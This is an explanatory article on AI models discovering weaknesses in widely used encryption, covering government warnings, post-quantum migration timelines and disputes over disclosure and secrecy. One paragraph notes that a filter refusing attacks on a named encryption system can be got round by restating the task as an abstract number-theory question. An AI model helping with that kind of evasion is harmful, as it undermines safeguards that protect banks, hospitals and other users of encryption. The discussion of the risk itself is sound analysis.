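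The keys work because some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in reverse. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding the two factors of 10,403 takes longer. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on this difference. In RSA-2048, which protects many websites and bank connections, the number to factor has about 617 digits.

Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind cryptographic algorithms have no quick solution. People trust these problems because mathematicians have searched for quick solutions for decades without finding any. A new discovery could therefore weaken every product that uses the affected algorithm, even if the programmers made no mistakes.

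But a weakness is not necessarily a break, as Knodel (2026) stresses in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm would take the fastest computer 100 million years. If a discovery made the attack a million times faster, it would still take 100 years. A second discovery of the same size would cut that to 53 minutes. A series of discoveries could therefore be as dangerous as one spectacular breakthrough, as Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge* also points out.

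### What officials have confirmed

On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer algorithms, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In a joint statement the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

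The two messages seemed to conflict. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thinks they are about different questions. The joint statement is about whether attackers can break well-built encryption now. The NSA was also thinking of adversaries who already collect encrypted messages and plan to read them once they can.

Britain's NCSC then confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

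Two anonymous sources familiar with the research told the Financial Times that it did not break RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. It says the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If these accounts are right, the companies have made serious progress against cryptography in use but do not yet have a general way to read private messages.

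### Why replacement takes years

The newer algorithms are called "post-quantum" because they were designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory solve some of the old problems quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*). These algorithms use different mathematics, so the weaknesses announced in December do not affect them.

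Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. The change is slower for organisations, which must first find every place where they use the old algorithms, including inside products they bought from others. Some devices check signatures with code or keys built into the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes these as difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the devices.

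US government deadlines run from 2030 for the most important systems to 2035 for the rest. Britain wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, finish the most urgent work by 2031 and the whole change by 2035, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The NCSC did not bring these dates forward after the December warning, but Whitehouse said they "aren't optional".

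OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to finish replacing their systems' algorithms in several years' time. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Such a rushed change is expensive, so it is better evidence of how seriously they take the findings than the wording of their statement. Both companies are obvious targets for foreign spies, so their schedule may be stricter than most businesses need.

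Replacing an algorithm late does more harm to secrecy than to signatures. If a company replaces a signature algorithm before anyone can break it, and stops accepting the old signatures, later forgeries are useless. But a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them later if the algorithm is broken. A medical record that a hospital sends in 2030 may need to stay private until 2060. Changing the encryption in 2031 protects later records, but anyone who copied the earlier one still has 29 years to find a way to read it.

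### A hazardous result and a celebrated skill

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it could limit the danger by controlling who used the model. A cryptographic result stays dangerous even if the company deletes the model that found it, because researchers have read the result and a thief could copy their notes. The company must therefore guard both the result and any model able to find it again. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

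Unlike a software flaw that users can patch, a weakness in a common algorithm could remain useful to attackers for a decade, and even longer against stored messages.

The skill involved is mathematical research, for which the same companies' models are celebrated. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community that maintains Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. Although the proof does not break any code, finding a new argument about prime numbers takes much the same ability as finding a shortcut through a problem that protects bank transfers. The three US agencies made this connection in their joint statement, which introduced the threat to cryptography by describing frontier models'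 success with unsolved mathematical problems.

This makes the usual safeguards hard to apply to mathematics. A filter can refuse a request to attack a named encryption system, but an attacker can restate the task as an abstract question about numbers that looks like one a number theorist would ask. The published thresholds for biology and cyberattacks were not designed to measure this ability, and outsiders cannot know whether the classified US test measures it.

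Strict filters would also hinder the people who make encryption safer, because cryptographers test an algorithm by trying to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is choosing its next encryption algorithms, and a fault is much easier to deal with if it is found before everybody has installed the algorithm. Giving vetted cryptographers access would reduce how much a filter hinders this work, though much useful mathematics comes from people outside that field.

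### From private disclosure to no publication

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. In 2026, AI companies handled four sets of cryptographic findings in quite different ways.

| Announced | Finding | Effect on systems in use | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic: attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher | None at present | Published |
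| Early November | Google DeepMind: two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA | Concerns an outdated key size | Announced openly |
| 30 November | Anthropic: theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | No practical effect | Shared privately, then published |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic: unnamed weaknesses | Affects some algorithms in use | Reported to the US government, details withheld |

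Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results from Mythos Preview. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* covers the second case, in which human experts guided AI agents for a few weeks. Being open was easier to justify in the second case because RSA-2048, whose keys are twice as long, had been the usual choice for years. The companies seem to have published less when more people could be hurt, which is a sensible rule.

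The December case differs from the custom in two ways. No single maker can fix a mathematical weakness, because thousands of organisations have built the same algorithm into their products. The companies have also set no date for publication. Waiting until everyone had switched might delay it until 2035 or later.

The choice of recipient matters too, because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could also use a weakness reported to it for spying. Its public call for faster replacement is good evidence that it put defence first in this case. But the agency has no duty to protect foreign hospitals or banks, which have to rely on what it chooses to pass on. Officials also briefed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle, according to HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*, and technology companies are still pressing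 the government for more details.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The companies can publish next year if secrecy proves unnecessary, but they cannot withdraw a publication that proves harmful. Organisations can move to the new standards without knowing how an attack on the old ones works, whereas an attacker needs the method. Even naming an algorithm would help rivals, because they would know where to direct their computing power and that the search was likely to succeed.

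Because of this, outsiders have to guess how serious the danger is. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy in Paris, told Bloomberg that officials would probably have managed the announcement differently if they feared an immediate threat to cryptocurrencies. That is a reasonable inference, but an expert should not have to judge a mathematical claim by how officials announce it. Investors were guessing too. The NSA had not said that Bitcoin was affected, but Bitcoin fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of the warning to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). It had already lost about a quarter of its value in November, so the warning was not the only cause of its decline.

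Partial secrecy can also fail embarrassingly. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that before Anthropic published its November papers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of one paper's title. A hash hides a text only if people can't guess the text, and by the next morning somebody had guessed the title. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy for "unnecessary panic". Mowshowitz disagrees, and points out that people who dismissed the affair because those papers were harmless were proved wrong within days.

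Outside experts could check some findings without making them public. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that a complete, fast attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A company could even keep the code private and demonstrate the attack by recovering keys that outsiders had chosen. A partial speed-up is much harder to check, because a computer can confirm the proof, but human experts still have to judge whether the theorem means what its authors think. The December findings seem closer to partial speed-ups, so someone outside the company would have to read them.

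More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess Anthropic's November papers, and found that the attack fell far short of threatening the new standards. The group has asked AI companies to report which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks would be especially useful because they would help organisations choose algorithms without giving attackers a method. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention any outside review of the December findings in their statement. The group could review those findings confidentially, which would answer much of the complaint about secrecy at little risk.

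### How long a secret can last

Keeping the weaknesses secret helps only until someone else discovers them. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. If they found the same ones, a third laboratory could probably find them too, and if they found different ones, there are likely to be more that nobody has found yet. During 2026, open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skill. They may be further behind in mathematics, but the gap would have to be many years for the weaknesses to stay secret until the old algorithms are no longer in use.

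The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei writes that officials feared China might steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies' joint statement suggests that they are still running tests.

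Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. A full pause would leave American defenders unaware of faults that others might find, including faults in the new standards that the defenders are hurrying to install. Limiting the work to a small, well-guarded team is easier to justify, because it reduces the risk of theft and lets the search continue.

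According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he calls the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking".
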